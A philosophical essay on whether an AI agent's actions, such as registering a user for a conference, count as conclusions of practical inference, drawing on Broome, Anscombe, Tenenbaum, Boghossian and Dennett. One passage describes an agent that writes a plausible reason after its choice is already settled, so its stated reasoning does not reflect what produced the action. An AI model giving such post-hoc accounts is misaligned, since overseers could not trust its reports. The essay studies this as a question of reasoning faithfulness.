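# AI agents' actions as conclusions of practical inference

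## Practical inference and three ways to check one

Practical inference is reasoning from an end, and from facts about how to reach it, to an intention or an action. In an example from the philosopher John Broome's *Practical Reasoning and Inference*, a person intends to attend a conference, learns that the organisers admit only people who have registered in advance, and registers. Broome describes her intention to attend and her new belief as together causing an intention to register. Other people can check what she did by asking whether registering made sense given her aim, whether she really had that aim and that belief, and whether she registered because of them.

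Suppose a user asks an AI agent, a system that repeatedly observes an environment and chooses actions in it, to arrange attendance at the same conference. The agent opens the same web page, finds the same requirement and submits the registration form in the user's name. In both records, an observer would find an end, a fact and an action that fits them. People dispute whether the agent's action is a conclusion in the same sense as the person's, partly because they check different things.

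The answer affects how people explain what agents do. Most philosophers separate reasons that favour an action from reasons that guided whoever took it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains. An operator who wants to predict the agent's next registration needs the guiding kind, if there is one. The answer also affects responsibility. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that people can grade a language model's outputs as correct or incorrect without the model being answerable for them, and leaves responsibility with designers, deployers, users and institutions. Those people may discover a mistake too late to prevent it. *Never the Number* (2026), a paper on making AI systems refuse requests they cannot support, points out that a right figure can later contradict a wrong one, but an executed action has already happened. Finally, the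 answer affects whether people should attribute a mind to the agent. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as an intentional agent. On that approach, if the best explanation of the registration needs an aim and a belief, this counts in favour of attributing them to the agent.

### How a language-model agent acts

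Most AI agents today are built around a language model, which computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Software picks a token, often with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A model on its own only generates text, as *Choice via AI* (2026) puts it, while an agent can carry out procedures in the world through the software around the model.

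In the conference case, that software first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. One tool might fetch web pages and another submit forms. The model then usually generates some written reasoning, also called chain of thought, perhaps a sentence about needing to find out how people get in. It then generates a tool call, a structured output that names a tool and fills in its inputs, here the address of the conference page. The software recognises the format, fetches the page and adds its text, called the observation, to the model's input. The model runs again on everything so far, generating brief reasoning about the registration requirement and a second tool call with the user's name and email address in the right fields. The software submits the form and adds the confirmation as a new observation, and the loop continues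 until the model generates a final message.

The model generates the tool call from text that includes its written reasoning, so the reasoning can influence the call. It is not guaranteed to, because the model can also draw on the whole earlier prompt. Researchers disagree about how to interpret this reasoning. According to *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026), newer models can try out paths, identify their own errors and work towards a solution, which looks more like genuine problem-solving than the text prediction of earlier models. Keshet sees the same statistical generation of tokens with more intermediate steps.

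In machine learning, "inference" usually means prediction, as *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) observes, and in that sense every tool call is the product of an inference. Philosophers use the word in a narrower and much older sense.

### The practical syllogism

In the fourth century BC, Aristotle asked in *De Motu Animalium*, Chapter 7, why thought sometimes leads to action and sometimes does not. He compared acting with drawing a conclusion in science. Someone who puts two scientific premises together sees a truth, whereas practical premises "result in a conclusion which is an action". For example, I need a covering, and a coat is a covering, so I need a coat; I ought to make what I need, so I make a coat. The maker works back from the coat to the first step and starts there. Aristotle divided the premises into those "of the good and of the possible". For the conference-goer,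 attending is the good, and the registration form makes it possible.

Later philosophers named this pattern the practical syllogism. Aristotle never used the phrase, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s De Motu Animalium* (2025), which also rejects the traditional reading of it as a picture of human deliberation. On its interpretation the syllogism is an analogy for what sets any animal moving, insects included: a desire meets the perception of something that would satisfy it, and the animal moves. The pattern therefore began, on this reading, as a theory of causes, and only later became a way of setting out someone's reasons. (Philosophers still argue over whether the conclusion is an action, as Aristotle wrote, or an intention or a belief.)

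Theoretical reasoning ends in a belief. In Broome's example, a person believes that platypuses are not mammals if they lay eggs, sees one laying an egg, and concludes that platypuses are not mammals. (The reasoning is valid, though the conclusion is false.) In *Practical Reason*, Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024) say that theoretical reasoning modifies beliefs, while practical reasoning modifies intentions. Beliefs and intentions also relate to the world in opposite ways, which Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated with a shopper who carries a list and a detective who lists what the shopper buys. As Thompson (1998) retells it in *Intention*, if the list and the basket disagree, the detective changes the list and the shopper changes the basket. Similarly, an agent that finds its user missing from the list of attendees can report the fact, as the detective would, or submit the form again.

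### Argument and process

Anyone could write down the person's inference (she will attend; she will not attend without registering; so she will register) and judge whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Whether she actually reasoned this way is a separate fact about her. Small (2022), in *The Practicality of Practical Inference*, describes separating a person's reasoning from the propositions and their logical relations as typical of current philosophy. Broome marks the separation by using "inference" for the relation among propositions and "reasoning" for the mental process. Peacocke (2026), in *Deductive Inference and Mental Agency*, argues that an account of deductive inference needs one relation among contents and another among mental actions, with the two properly coordinated.

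How much the process matters is less settled. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions*, the philosopher Candace Vogler judges an action's rationality by its steps. Chopping nuts is rational if it is a step towards making a salad and irrational if the salad is already finished, regardless of what the cook thought beforehand. Vogler sees herself as following Anscombe, who wrote that Aristotle's account "describes an order which is there whenever actions are done with intentions". McGinn quotes this remark in *Wittgenstein and Anscombe’s Intention* and connects it with the way we describe events.

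An agent's log of tool calls shows this kind of order when, for example, the agent fetches a page, fills in the form and then submits it. But Anscombe's remark concerns actions done with intentions. Developers train agents to complete tasks, so we would expect orderly logs whether or not anything in the agent amounts to an intention. Someone who wants to know about the process behind the actions therefore has to look at more than the log.

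### The form check, the premise check and the basing check

The form check tests whether the action follows from the end and the facts given as premises. Broome's rule for cases like this one is to derive an intention that q from an intention that p and a belief that if p then q. He also holds that rationality requires a person who intends an end, and believes that some means is needed for it, to intend the means if she believes it will not come about unless she intends it. If her department registers all its speakers, this last condition fails and the argument for filling in the form herself has a gap. Her argument therefore needs the premise that nobody else will register her, and the agent's needs the premise that nobody else will register the user. With these premises added, both arguments pass.

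An inference can pass even if its premises are false. If the web page is out of date and the organisers now admit anyone, registering still follows from the information the person and the agent had. Drawing on Anscombe, Small calls practical reasoning valid if its conclusion would be good given a good end and true premises, and sound if the end is also in fact good and the premises true. The end has to be stated, because the same fact can support opposite actions. If there are good Jersey cows at the Hereford market, someone who wants to buy one has a reason to go, while someone who wants to ruin the farm perhaps has a reason to stay away. Anscombe would not count the wanting as a premise, whereas Broome does count the intention. For checking, it is simplest to follow Broome and let "premises" cover both the end and the facts.

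The premise check asks whether the system has states that play the part of those premises. With a person the obvious method is to ask, though this can go wrong. Broome describes someone who decides in July to shop on a Thursday in late August, because the shops will be closed that Friday. In early August the plan slips their mind, and if asked they would say they will shop on the Friday as usual. Yet they still have the intention, and when the week comes they will remember and go on the Thursday. With the agent, the sentence about registration in its prompt is weak evidence, since a program can store a page and never use it. Better evidence would be an agent that gives the user the right deadline, warns about the fee and books a train for the right day, because something in it would then be playing the part of the end and the fact. Whether that something must be a belief or an intention in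 the full sense is a further dispute.

The basing check, the hardest of the three, is whether those states produced the action or merely accompanied it. For the person, this means asking whether she would have left the form alone had she learned that admission was open to all. For the agent, anyone with access can replay the task with an altered page and see whether the form still goes in. Researchers can also intervene further inside the agent. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) places agents in a simple grid world and modifies either the reasoning text or the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output, to test their effect on the choice of action. The paper uses "belief" and "commitment" only as operational descriptions of measured behaviour and internal representations.

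Even a clear finding that a reason caused an action doesn't settle whether the agent acted for that reason. Donald Davidson, the philosopher most responsible for the view that reasons are causes, imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go for that reason. Singh, in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, reports that Davidson and his successors have struggled to say how a reason must cause an action for the agent to be acting for that reason. Anscombe thought the search hopeless. In her view, the agent's own understanding of what she is doing connects the reason to the action, and no causal link could establish that connection, so the replay experiment would not settle the basing question.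 Most philosophers have sided with Davidson that reasons are causes, and experimenters who intervene on AI agents rely on something like his view.

Some philosophers, such as Paul Boghossian, hold that the right causes are not enough for inference and that a reasoner must also *take* the premises to support the conclusion. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum reply, in a discussion reviewed in *How LLMs Might Think* (2026), that a rule built into the reasoner's architecture can guide inference without any such attitude. It would be easier for an AI agent to meet their condition than Boghossian's. Engineers have mostly not addressed the question. According to the abstract of an ICML conference talk, *“Reasoning” models, philosophy of inference, and artificial epistemic agency*, research on whether written reasoning is faithful to the underlying computation has largely treated faithfulness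 as a pattern of inputs and outputs, with little attempt to define reasoning.

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, arrive at criteria for AI agency that closely resemble these checks. An agent's actions must rest on its beliefs and desires, follow rationally from its understanding of the world, and be traceable to those states as their cause. Their example is a person who wants to eat, believes the fridge is in the kitchen, and turns on the light to get to it. They apply the criteria to programs that explicitly store probabilities about the world and preferences over what to observe, so an observer can look up each step. A language model doesn't store labelled beliefs and preferences in this way, so the premise and basing checks require experiments for an agent built on one.

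### Agents that fail a check

Suppose the agent has the right end, registering its user for a conference, and has correctly identified that the conference requires its own form, but it submits the form for a workshop that the same organisers run in the same week. The action does not follow from that end and that fact, so the agent fails the form check. It can still pass the other two checks if the end and the fact did lead to the submission through a bad step, such as treating any form from those organisers as good enough. On Broome's account, a person who follows a faulty rule is still reasoning, only incorrectly. If the agent instead misread the page and took the workshop form for the conference form, registering for the workshop follows from its premises, but one of them is false. A developer would have to fix different things in the two cases.

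A fixed script that fills in every registration form it meets would do what the person did, and the argument anyone would write down for its action would be flawless. But the script fails the premise check, because nothing in it stands for the conference, the user's wish to go or the rule about admission. If the user cancels the trip, the script registers them anyway. The basing check cannot be applied, since the script has no such states to produce its action. Someone may still say that the script "wants" to get its user in, much as people say that a thermometer "thinks" the room is warm. Keshet uses the thermometer to illustrate meaning that comes entirely from the people who interpret a device, and he puts language models in the same class, so on his view the original agent would do no better than the script in this respect. Critics of that view can point out that the original agent, unlike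 the script, might well drop the task when the user cancels.

In the remaining case, the agent writes a good reason after its choice is already settled. Suppose the developer's prompt includes a worked example that ends in a registration, and this alone leads the model to settle on submitting the form before it has generated any reasoning. It then writes that the user wants to attend, that the conference requires registration and that it will therefore register. All of this is true, and the agent could use the same information correctly if the user asked about deadlines. Only the basing check catches the problem, because the agent still submits the form when the task is replayed with a page that offers open admission. People may do something similar. Singh notes that many philosophers, drawing on psychological work by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, now think we often make up the reasons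 for which we acted, though critics dispute that reading of the results. Where the reason appears in the log is weak evidence of whether the agent acted on it, since a reason written before the tool call may have had no effect on the call, and one written afterwards may accurately report what did.

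## What philosophers take the conclusion to be

Much of the argument over whether a practical inference ends in an action, an intention or a belief concerns cases where the action never starts or goes wrong. Suppose the conference-goer decides on Monday to register on Tuesday morning, but falls ill that night and spends the week in hospital without ever opening the form. She seems to have finished working out what to do, so her conclusion can't have been the registration, which never took place. Or suppose she stays well and opens the form on Tuesday, but clicks the wrong button and deletes her account. She has then done something her reasoning didn't support.

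### An action or an intention

Anscombe followed Aristotle in taking the conclusion to be an action, one "whose point is shewn by the premises" (quoted by Small). Wiland (*In the Beginning Was the Doing*, 2013) adds that if the conclusion is an action, one of the premises must be an action too. For example, a person can reason from browsing journal abstracts to reading a particular article. This view would suit AI agents, whose tool calls mostly continue something they are already doing.

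*The Conclusion of Practical Reason* (Tenenbaum 2007) defends the action view and begins with objections to it. Suppose someone wants to read in the bedroom and believes she must turn on the light to do so, but hits the alarm switch by mistake. The action view seems to imply that she reasoned stupidly, from wanting to read to setting off an alarm, when she was only clumsy. In another example, Larry decides at 11:45 to phone a restaurant at noon but dies at 11:55. His death seems to have prevented the action but not the reasoning.

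Cases like Larry's favour the view that the conclusion is an intention. According to Broome (2002), in *Practical reasoning*, reasoning alone can take someone only as far as forming an intention, and whether the action follows depends on other things, such as bodies, websites and luck. Fink (2013), in *What is (Correct) Practical Reasoning?*, points out that even Aristotle's thinker goes for a walk only "if nothing prevents or compels him", which suggests that the reasoning can finish without the walk. The thinker might also forget, or be interrupted by a phone call. Fink therefore looks for a state that tends to cause the action without further reasoning. An intention fits this description, but a belief that one ought to act does not, because a weak-willed person can hold it and never form the intention.

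The intention view handles both opening cases easily. The woman in hospital reached her conclusion and never carried it out, and the woman who clicked the wrong button reached the same conclusion and carried it out badly. However, Fink and Broome define reasoning as a process that leads from some mental states to another. This rules out an action as the conclusion without argument, so the argument for the intention view has to rest on the cases. Fink acknowledges that the definition has this effect and doesn't consider it a disadvantage.

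Tenenbaum replies that the reasoning does not end with an intention. Suppose the reader's computer blocks the shortest way to the light switch, and she shoves the computer aside and breaks it. She has carried out her intention to turn on the light, but in a way that goes against her own preferences, so she has acted irrationally. Since nothing was wrong with her beliefs or aims, Tenenbaum concludes that her reasoning was at fault, and so continued after she had formed the intention.

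She could try to form a more detailed intention that specifies the route. But that intention would still allow her to flip the switch with her mouth, and she might notice broken glass on the floor that she couldn't see when she set out. She could intend to turn on the light in some way that does no disproportionate harm, but she would still have to find that way. Because an intention is more general than the particular action that carries it out, on Tenenbaum's view something about the action always remains to be justified.

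A defender of the intention view could say that the agent forms a new, smaller intention at each point where she could change course. Tenenbaum answers with the example of a skilled tennis player who decides to hit a hard shot to the open side of the court. The player forms no further intention about the angle of her racket, yet she stays in control throughout and would send the ball elsewhere if a child ran onto the court.

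This argument lets Tenenbaum account for the failures. Larry never drew an unconditional conclusion, because he never phoned. The clumsy reader did draw one, which was her particular, outward action of trying to turn on the light. By the same reasoning, the conclusion drawn by the woman who deleted her account was her attempt to register, and the woman in hospital had not yet concluded anything.

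The reply about Larry is the hardest to accept, since at 11:50 he had nothing left to think about. Tenenbaum's case against intentions also assumes that someone who acts irrationally must have gone wrong in a belief, an aim, reasoning or some other irrational process. An intention theorist can say that the reader who breaks her computer reasoned well and then acted carelessly. The tennis player example even supports this answer, because it shows that people can control an action skilfully without reasoning about each part of it.

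Alvarez (2010), in *Reasons for Action and Practical Reasoning*, allows the conclusion to be an action when the person acts at once and a decision when the time for acting is still to come. Tenenbaum doubts that this compromise is stable. Nearly all actions take time and some skill, so if his argument works at all, few intentions could count as conclusions.

### A belief about what one will do

Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, hold that an intention is a belief that one will do something, held because of practical reasoning. One student may say "I am going to fail this exam" after seeing how little work they have done, and another because they have decided to fail, perhaps to impress somebody. Both believe the same thing about the future, but the first bases the belief on evidence that failure is likely, and the second on the thought that failing would be worthwhile.

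The obvious objection to treating intentions as beliefs is that beliefs should follow evidence. Marušić and Schwenkler reply that a belief commits a person to a claim's being true, and that people can accept a claim either to reflect the truth or, where the matter is up to them, to create it. When a friend asks Daniel whether he will be at a wedding, he thinks about the cost, the company and whether he owes it to anyone to attend, rather than how often he has gone to weddings before. Then he answers "I'll be there". If his intention is his belief, he needs no further step to get from deciding to go to expecting to go. Marušić and Schwenkler offer this as the best explanation of how people talk and plan, but accept that other views could explain the same facts by adding a link between intention and belief.

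People often intend things they doubt they will manage, which looks like a problem for Marušić and Schwenkler. A good but imperfect basketball player intends to score from the free-throw line and knows that he may well miss. According to Marušić and Schwenkler, his intention and his belief have the same precondition, that he doesn't shoot wrongly. Likewise, Petra intends to fly to Paris unless the airline goes on strike, and believes that she will fly there unless it does. On this account, the woman in hospital reached a real conclusion on Monday. It turned out false if she believed without qualification that she would register, but not if she believed that she would register unless something stopped her.

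Such conditions ought to show in advance in what a person says and does, so it shouldn't be possible to add them afterwards to rescue any failed intention. If Petra has the strike in mind, she will say only that she intends to fly, and she won't book a hotel room that she can't cancel. Broome's forgetful shopper is a harder case. The shopper still intends to shop on the Thursday but, if asked, would say Friday. If intentions are beliefs, the shopper believes both. Marušić and Schwenkler could accept this, since they think people can be wrong about what they believe, but then someone who has merely forgotten a plan would have inconsistent beliefs.

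The belief view also has to separate what people intend from what they merely foresee. Petra believes that her flight will add to global warming, but she doesn't intend this. Marušić and Schwenkler explain the difference by the grounds of the two beliefs. Petra bases her belief that she will fly on the fact that flying is a way of getting to Paris. Her belief about global warming is based on evidence, and adding to the warming is not a means to anything she wants.

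### What makes the step correct

Whatever the conclusion is, some ways of reaching it are good reasoning and others are not. Broome's earlier account, which Fink sets out and largely accepts, explains the difference by ordinary logic. Let E be the end and M a means without which E will not happen. When someone follows Broome's rule from intending E to intending M, the contents of the attitudes form a valid argument, and they would form the same argument if the person merely believed all of them:

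| Content | In practical reasoning | In theoretical reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| E | intended | believed |
| E only if M | believed | believed |
| So M | intended | believed |

In Fink's example, E is attending a philosophy seminar and M is being at the faculty at 4.30. If E and "E only if M" are both true, M must be true too. Intending E means being set on making it true, so nobody can rationally intend E, accept that E requires M, and not be set on making M true.

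Broome later found this too permissive. Suppose the conference-goer can get there only by taking a lift from an efficient colleague, who will make sure that she registers. She will then attend only if she registers, but her registration will be a side effect of taking the lift, and she does not need to form an intention about it. Broome therefore requires her to believe that without M, E would fail *because* M was missing, and also that M is up to her.

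A second difficulty is that one can reason backwards along logical relations. It is irrational to intend to attend, believe that one must register oneself, and yet not intend to register. Someone could restore consistency by dropping the belief, concluding that since she intends to attend and doesn't intend to register, registration must not be necessary. That is obviously bad reasoning. An AI agent would make the same mistake if it failed to submit a form and then treated the form as optional.

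Broome's solution is that reasoning is correct if it follows a rule, permitted by rationality, for basing one attitude on others. Rationality permits her to base an intention to register on her end and her beliefs about the means, but not to base a change of belief on her lack of an intention. He admits that this explains little without an account of when and why such basing is permissible. He also says he cannot analyse basing itself, beyond requiring that some attitudes cause another in the right way. So even a detailed account of correct practical reasoning does not define the relation that the basing check is meant to detect.

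### Means that are enough but not required

Most everyday choices don't have the form that Broome describes. A hungry person eats a sandwich, though soup would have done as well. She wants to satisfy her hunger (E) and believes that if she eats the sandwich (M), she will satisfy it. But M does not follow from E and "if M, then E", and inferring it would be a fallacy in theoretical reasoning.

One possible solution is to describe the end more exactly. Perhaps she wanted the quickest lunch, and only the sandwich would give her that. Small replies that people often choose the more pleasant of two routes without aiming for the most pleasant one. They could have taken the other route without giving up anything they were pursuing. He also argues that the proposal wrongly focuses on whether a means is necessary, when what matters is whether it will achieve the end. There is no point in starting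 the car if the garage door won't open, even though driving to work requires starting it.

Mitchell (1990) reports in *Validity and Practical Reasoning* that several writers have argued that practical reasoning has its own kind of validity. Anthony Kenny worked out one version in the 1960s, the logic of satisfactoriness. Just as rules for theoretical reasoning ensure that people never pass from truths to falsehoods, Kenny's rules ensure that they never pass from a plan that will satisfy their desires to one that won't. He obtained these rules by reversing ordinary logic, so that if a plan P and facts F together entail a goal G, a person who has the goal G and believes F may infer P. For instance, "I hug Fred" entails "I hug someone", so a person who wants to hug someone may decide to hug Fred.

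An added goal can defeat such an inference, as Tenenbaum's example of a reader shows. She wants enough light to read by and believes that the ceiling light will provide it, so Kenny's rule permits her to turn it on. The rule still permits this if the light will wake her children, who are asleep nearby, because the plan still achieves her goal. But if she also wants the children to stay asleep, her plan has to achieve both goals, and turning on the ceiling light would prevent the second. The rule then no longer permits it, though it might permit using a torch. In deductive reasoning about what is true, by contrast, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added.

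Philosophers call reasoning defeasible when further considerations can overturn it in this way. Defeasibility makes the result of the form check depend on how many goals the checker writes down. An agent told only to register its user passes Kenny's test if it buys a £900 ticket. The same purchase fails if the user also wanted to spend less than £300.

Anscombe raised several objections to Kenny's logic. One is that a person cannot use it to infer a step that is necessary but not sufficient, such as registering for a conference that she must also travel to. Small thinks this is easily repaired, because she can adopt the step as part of a plan that is sufficient. Another objection is that the logic permits useless additions to a plan. Attending the conference and repainting the kitchen together entail attending the conference, so a person who wants to attend may infer the combined plan. Kenny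 accepted this, on the grounds that the extra task does no harm unless it conflicts with another of her goals. But repainting the kitchen does nothing to get her to the conference, and Anscombe took the result as a sign that something was wrong with the theory.

Jonathan Dancy abandons the comparison with proof. Raz quotes him as writing that practical reasoning "will have neither premises nor conclusion", though Raz notes that Dancy still talks of its conclusions.

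### The "Why?" question

Anscombe's most basic complaint was that philosophers treat practical reasoning as ordinary reasoning that happens to end in "I ought to do such-and-such". Such reasoning shows that a proposition is true, and a person can accept the proof without acting on it. Marušić and Schwenkler repeat her remark that reasoning about what one ought to do is no more a special kind of reasoning than reasoning about mince pies.

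Anscombe's own example is a man who reflects that vitamin X is good for men over 60, that pigs' tripes are full of it, that he is over 60 and that here are some tripes. So he takes some. His premises prove at most that the dish is a kind of food that is good for him, not that he will eat it or even that he should, since he might be full or a vegetarian. Anscombe insists that he is still reasoning, because the premises show what is good about taking some.

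To bring out this kind of order, she asked "Why?" about actions. In her example, a man is moving his arm up and down. Asked why, he says he is pumping water. Asked why he is doing that, he says he is filling a house's cistern, and asked why again, he says the water is poisoned and he means to kill the people inside. Each answer gives the purpose of what the man described before, so one action has a series of descriptions running from means to end. He need not have thought through these steps, but he can give the answers without observing himself, because he knows what he is doing and why.

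"Why?" can ask for causes or evidence as well as for reasons for acting, and Marušić and Schwenkler use this difference to separate intentions from predictions. "Because the exam is so hard" could give a student's evidence that she will fail, or her reason for choosing to fail in order to prove a point. The question can also be asked about actions that are never finished. If the website crashes while the conference-goer is halfway through the form, she can still say why she was filling it in, so defenders of the action view have a way to address interruptions.

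In *Intention*, Anscombe thought that practical reasoning had a different form from theoretical reasoning. By the 1970s she thought the main difference was what people use the premises for. Suppose that putting certain substances in the soil feeds the plants, and that feeding them makes them grow spectacularly. An observer who finds the substances in the soil can predict the growth, and a gardener who wants the growth can add the substances. On Anscombe's later view, both use the same logic, in opposite directions.

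Small agrees that the reasoning is practical because of its use, which is to achieve an end by finding something the person can do. But he argues that this use requires the gardener to think "I can do B by doing A", not just "if A happens, B will happen". In an example he borrows from Anton Ford, someone knows that cutting the wire to the detonator would disarm a bomb but can't tell which wire that is. The knowledge is useless until the person can think "I can do it by cutting *this* one". The reasoning is incomplete until it arrives at something the person can do straight away, so perception and skill are part of the reasoning itself.

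This also explains why useless additions don't count. Repainting the kitchen is not a way of getting to a conference, even though doing both entails getting there. Small's account is demanding because its premises have to be first-personal. If Will Small knew that Will Small can do B by doing A, he could not reason from this to doing A unless he also knew that he was Will Small. Broome's requirement that the means be "up to me" has a similar first-personal element, so on either account a reasoner must be able to represent itself as the one who will act.

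### What each view would have us check in an AI agent

On the action view, a developer should examine the tool call the software executed, including its actual inputs and effects. If the conference site was down and the form never went through, the agent's conclusion was at most an attempt to register. Tenenbaum's argument implies that showing that registering made sense in general is not enough, because the particular call needs justifying, including side effects the agent could foresee, such as charging the wrong card. On Small's version, the developer would also ask whether the agent had identified this form as the one it could use to register the user.

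On the intention view, the tool call comes too late to be the conclusion. The conclusion is an earlier state that settles what the agent will do and leads to the call without further reasoning. This state should also persist if the call fails. If the site returns an error, an agent in that state would try again or write to the organisers, and it would not book the user on a trip for the same dates in the meantime. An agent could therefore make a successful call without having reached a conclusion, or reach one and be switched off before making the call.

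The belief view requires the agent to represent that it will itself register the user, and to hold that representation because registering serves the user's end. This is especially hard to establish for a language model, which learns by predicting text. The model might simply be forecasting, from what agents in similar records usually do, that the agent in this record will register. Marušić and Schwenkler suggest that prediction and intention can be told apart by how people respond when they learn that an action will be difficult. Someone who was only predicting the action becomes less confident that it will happen, whereas someone who intends it may look for a way round the obstacle, as long as the end still seems worth the effort. A developer could tell the agent that the form often fails and see whether it merely lowers its estimate of success or looks for another way to register the user.

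## Arguments over whether the system needs beliefs and intentions

An agent that finds a form broken and looks for another way to register its user behaves as though it had an intention. Whether it has also drawn a conclusion depends on what inference requires. Some philosophers think the reasoner must have a further attitude that connects the premises to the conclusion. Others focus more on what it takes to have a belief or an intention, and on whether behaviour alone can show that an agent has one.

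### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) asks what distinguishes an inference from a mere series of thoughts. Suppose someone wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, knows that if it rained the streets are wet, concludes that they are wet and chooses shoes accordingly. As with Davidson's climber, causation alone isn't enough. A depressed man's thought that he is enjoying himself may regularly make him think of all the suffering in the world, yet he doesn't infer one from the other. Boghossian proposes the taking condition, which requires the reasoner to take the premises to support the conclusion and to draw the conclusion because of that.

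The condition fits the idea that reasoning is something people do to work out what follows from their beliefs. It would also explain why nobody can infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic. The theorem is true, but without a proof an ordinary person can't take the axioms to support it.

It is much harder to say what taking is. If it is one more belief, it leads to a regress that Lewis Carroll set out in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept that two sides of a triangle are equal. The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that the two sides are equal to the same thing, but doesn't accept that the conclusion follows. So Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept that if those two claims are true, the conclusion is true. The Tortoise agrees, has Achilles write this down as a third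 premise, and asks why anyone who accepts all three must accept the conclusion. Achilles needs a fourth premise to answer, then a fifth, and some months later they have reached a thousand and one.

At some point a reasoner, including an AI agent, has to move from premises to a conclusion without adding another premise to justify the move. A developer could add a line to the prompt saying that if the user wants to attend and the conference requires registration, the agent should submit the form. The model would still have to get from the prompt to the tool call.

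Boghossian considers leaving the extra belief, that the premises support the conclusion, in the background, so that it isn't itself a premise. But then he would have to say how a background belief differs from one that the conclusion is based on, and basing is what he set out to explain. Beliefs about support also seem too sophisticated for some reasoners. A child playing hide-and-seek may have no concept of one claim supporting another, but can still see a friend's bicycle against a tree, think that the friend wouldn't have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, and look behind the hedge instead.

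Boghossian prefers to say that the reasoner follows a rule, but this explanation is also circular if following a rule requires an inference. For example, someone whose rule is to answer every email at once may have to understand the rule, notice that an email has arrived and conclude that it needs an answer now. Boghossian ends by accepting that rule-following can't be analysed further. That may be right, but it gives a developer nothing to look for in an agent.

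### Weaker conditions

Wright (2012) responds to these difficulties by dropping the taking condition, and *Inference Without the Taking Condition* also argues that people can infer a conclusion without representing the premises as supporting it. McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, review the arguments for the condition and find that other explanations work equally well. On the depressed man, for example, Boghossian concedes that taking must itself cause the conclusion "in the right way". McHugh and Way reply that an account of the right way will probably rule out the depressed man without mentioning taking.

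They keep a weaker condition, that a reasoner *treats* the premises as supporting the conclusion. This means handling the premises in a way that would be appropriate only if they did support it, which doesn't require any thought about support. They also accept that it is irrational to draw a conclusion while believing that the premises don't support it. An agent that submitted the form while writing that nothing about the conference called for registration would at least appear to break this rule.

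Applying the taking condition to actions raises a further problem. Boghossian sets practical reasoning aside, and Broome (2012), in *Comments on Boghossian*, doubts that the condition applies there. The conference-goer reasons from an intention to attend to an intention to register. She doesn't take the proposition that she will attend to support the proposition that she will register, the way rain supports wet streets. She may think that one intention supports the other, but Boghossian's condition is about what people believe or intend, not their states of believing or intending it.

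On Broome's own account, a person follows a rule if she is disposed to take a certain step and the step seems right to her relative to that rule. An essential part of "seeming right" is being open to correction, so the step would stop seeming right if she checked it and it failed. Broome doesn't mean a feeling. For example, someone who answers "54" when asked for nine sixes can check by taking 6 from 60, while someone who picks 54 at random has nothing to check. Broome thinks that in theoretical reasoning this disposition amounts to taking the premises to support the conclusion. McHugh and Way object that it shows at most that the reasoner doesn't take the premises *not* to support it.

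Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, require even less. They count following a built-in rule as implicit taking, even when the reasoner is unaware of it. In one experiment they cite, people saw a sentence of the form "if p then q" for two and a half seconds, followed by "p" for a twentieth of a second, too briefly to notice. This made "q" easier to process. Glimpsing "q" did not make "p" easier to process, which suggests that people were following a rule of logic and not just linking ideas.

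Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum limit what counts as inference. The rule has to be general, so a device built to go from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" would not be inferring anything, and neither is the script that fills in every registration form it finds. The step also has to respond to evidence. A person who learns that bananas are really red stops inferring "it is yellow" from "it is a banana", but a mere association between two ideas remains after such news and fades only when the person repeatedly encounters one without the other. An agent that leaves the form alone once it reads that admission is open to all meets this requirement. It is harder to tell from outside whether the agent also fits their assumption that thoughts are built from reusable parts, as sentences are.

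### Two standards for having a belief

All these accounts start from a reasoner who already has beliefs. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, divides theories of belief into deep and shallow. On a deep theory, a belief is an internal state that represents some part of the world and helps cause behaviour in the right way. On a shallow theory, to believe something is to be disposed to respond in ways that would be appropriate if it were true, whatever produces the responses.

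Daniel Dennett's theory is shallow in that it ties belief to how we can predict a system's behavior. He distinguishes three ways to predict what a system will do: from the laws of physics, from what its designers built it to do, or by working out what it ought to believe and want and assuming it will act rationally. He calls the third the intentional stance. For example, if an animal is dehydrated and can see a pool, we predict that it will go to the pool, unless it has also seen a predator there. According to Dennett, anything we can predict reliably and extensively in this way really does have beliefs, as long as the other two methods couldn't feasibly predict its behavior. He also says we shouldn't attribute more detailed beliefs than our predictions require.

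A thermostat barely qualifies as having beliefs and desires. Dennett allows that it can be useful to describe a thermostat as wanting to maintain a certain state and acting when it believes the state is wrong. But it can't tell rooms or boilers from anything else, so on his view it believes only that something is too something. Anyone who knows how thermostats work can predict its behaviour just as well from its design. A deep theorist also has slight grounds for attributing a belief to it, since a state inside the thermostat varies with the temperature and switches the heating on. But that state does nothing else and doesn't combine with other states to produce new behaviour.

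The two standards lead to different conclusions about a giant lookup table. Imagine a machine that stores every possible record of a task up to some length, each with the tool call that a sensible person would make next. It would register users, cancel their registrations when they cancelled, and answer questions about deadlines. Nobody could build it, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10<sup>470</sup> different prompts of just 100 tokens. But if it existed, we could predict it very well by attributing beliefs and desires to it, and the only alternative would be to find the right row, which amounts to running the machine. By Dennett's test as stated, it is therefore a believer. A deep theorist would disagree, because no single state in the table stands for the conference's deadline. Changing the row that answers a question about the deadline would leave the row that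 books the train unchanged.

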